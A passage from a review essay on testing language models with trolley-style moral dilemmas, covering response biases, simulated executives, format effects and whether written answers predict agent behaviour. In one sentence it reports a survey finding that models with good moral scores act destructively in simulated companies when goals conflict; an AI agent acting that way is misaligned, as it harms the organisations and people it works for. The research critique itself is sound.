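| *I* (inaction) | 1.00 | .82 | .21 |

None of the three models responded much to consequences, so "utilitarian" describes none of them well. The top row contains the ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. On a conventional test, DeepSeek-R1 would look fairly "utilitarian" and Qwen strictly "deontological". But DeepSeek-R1 also accepted 58% of the harms that weren't worth it, so its answers resemble Emil's more than Carl's.

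The estimates are rough. Wu and Deng asked each question ten times, but with a setting that makes a model's output almost the same every time. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-twelfth, so each row is in effect based on 12 answers. Qwen's odd preference for acting when the harm was larger (58% against 42%) reflects a difference of only two stories. Some of the published confidence intervals also don't contain their own estimates.

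The yes–no bias is a further problem because accepting the act always means answering "yes" in these dilemmas. A model that tends to say "no" therefore gets a high *I* even if it has no preference for inaction. Llama3-8B and Qwen fit Cheung and colleagues' finding that models favour inaction, while DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern. Reversing half of the questions would show whether the models differ in how readily they accept the act or only in how readily they say "yes".

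*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) added a description of the consequences to 100 dilemmas. Between 73% and 97% of each model's decisions stayed the same. The models could often have inferred the consequences from the original dilemma, so the unchanged decisions don't prove that they ignored consequences.

### Standing in for people

Some researchers want to use models in place of participants who are hard to recruit. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI model to simulate 181 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They estimated how much each executive's public statements stressed harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and put these scores in the model's instructions. The simulated executives then judged six sacrificial dilemmas, and the researchers compared their judgments with those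 of 307 people in an earlier study.

Among the real people, concern about harm and concern about purity each predicted rejecting the sacrifice, with standardised coefficients of about −0.25. When the simulated executives drew on their whole profile, the coefficients ranged from −0.11 to +0.04 for harm and from −0.04 to +0.04 for purity over five runs. The five scores together explained at most 1.5% of the variation in the executives' answers. When they were told to consider one concern at a time, several coefficients changed sign between runs.

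Garzon-Vico and colleagues still conclude that the simulations reproduce the structure of human moral reasoning, and they suggest that the weaker aversion to harm may be realistic for executives. The weaker aversion could just as well be a failure of the simulation, and there is no way to tell which because no real executives took the test.

High correlations with human answers can also hide large errors, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high correlates perfectly with the true temperature. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

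### From answers to conduct

Many developers now use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a code editor. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that we can't safely infer an agent's behaviour from a model's answers, because the agent runs inside additional software and faces situations unlike a questionnaire. It supports this partly with research on people, including a finding that trolley-style answers don't predict real decisions. That overstates the evidence, since a 2025 study by Bostyn and colleagues found that answers modestly predicted who redirected real shocks. But the argument about software and situations doesn't depend on the research on people.

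*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models with good scores on tests of moral judgment can act destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflict. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee good behavior. The scores may still be useful, because models with bad scores might act destructively more often.

To learn whether models' answers to sacrificial dilemmas predict their behavior in agentic tasks, researchers would have to give many models both and correlate the results, which no one appears to have done. The nearest figure comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compared the values that models endorsed on a standard questionnaire with their decisions in everyday scenarios. Across ten values, the correlation averaged 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

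The scenario decisions were themselves answers to written questions, so even this doesn't link answers to conduct. The models also made almost identical decisions, and a test can't predict which models will behave worse if they hardly differ.

Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, came a little closer to conduct by having models make repeated choices. They adapted FeldmanHall's experiment, in which people can spend money to reduce someone else's shocks. It isn't a sacrificial dilemma, but it shows how much the format can matter. Here are the averages for 11 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen:

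| Version of the task | Average money kept |
| --- | --- |
| One choice, short description | £0.36 |
| One choice, fuller description | £0.55 |
| Repeated choices | £7.28 |
| Repeated choices, more realistic details | £7.31 |
| Repeated choices, with the victim's reactions described | £4.86 |

A researcher who used only the one-choice versions would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly unselfish. But Zhang and colleagues changed the question as well as the number of choices. The one-choice versions asked what the model would do, while the repeated ones asked how much it would spend on that trial, which makes an intermediate amount a natural answer. GPT-4o kept exactly £10 in every run of one repeated version, which looks more like a default than a judgment about pain.

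Descriptions of the victim's reactions made the models keep less on average, although two Qwen models kept nothing in any version. People in the original experiment instead kept more as the consequences became more real. The models received only a description of a hand moving, and no one got a shock in any version.

When someone asks a chatbot what to do, answering is itself a form of conduct, so Cheung and colleagues' results bear directly on how models advise people. If a model's recommendation flips when a user rephrases the question, the advice is faulty whatever the model's values are. Cheung and colleagues did not measure how much such advice changes what people do.

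### What the tests are good for

Written dilemmas are useful for studying models because they are cheap and the answers can be compared with existing results from people. On the Oxford scale, for example, 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries averaged 3.88 for impartial beneficence and 3.38 for instrumental harm, close to the averages in the original sample.

Some tests also work better on models than on people. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* asked each model to rate each of the nine statements 60 times. A person would remember their earlier ratings and try to be consistent, but a researcher can start a new conversation with a model for each rating. Researchers can therefore separate random variation from the effect of a changed word, which is very hard to do with Maria.

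The tests are especially good at exposing inconsistency, such as when a model argues against pulling the lever and then answers "yes". Detecting this doesn't require knowing the right answer to the dilemma. Ding and colleagues compared each answer with the explanation that came with it and found that the two conflicted in 8% of cases when the instructions specified no moral outlook and in 14% when they specified deontology.

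Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence that a model lacks a value than consistent answers are that it has one. If relabelling the options reverses a model's verdict, the verdict didn't come from a stable concern for the people on the tracks. A verdict that stays the same under every rewording may reflect such a concern, but it may also reflect a learned rule about how to answer trolley problems.

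The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rejected statements about instrumental harm more firmly than the average person did, across six wordings of the instructions. To conclude that GPT-4 is averse to harming people for a greater good, we would also need to see it avoid such harm in unfamiliar tasks where nobody mentions a moral choice.

Even the modest statement applies only to the version tested. Between Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score for impartial beneficence fell from 5.82, far above the human average, to 3.15, below it. The models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so developers would need to test newer ones. They could also run the same models as agents in simulated jobs where helping several people means harming one. If the written answers predicted what the agents did, developers could use the written test instead of the more expensive simulations.
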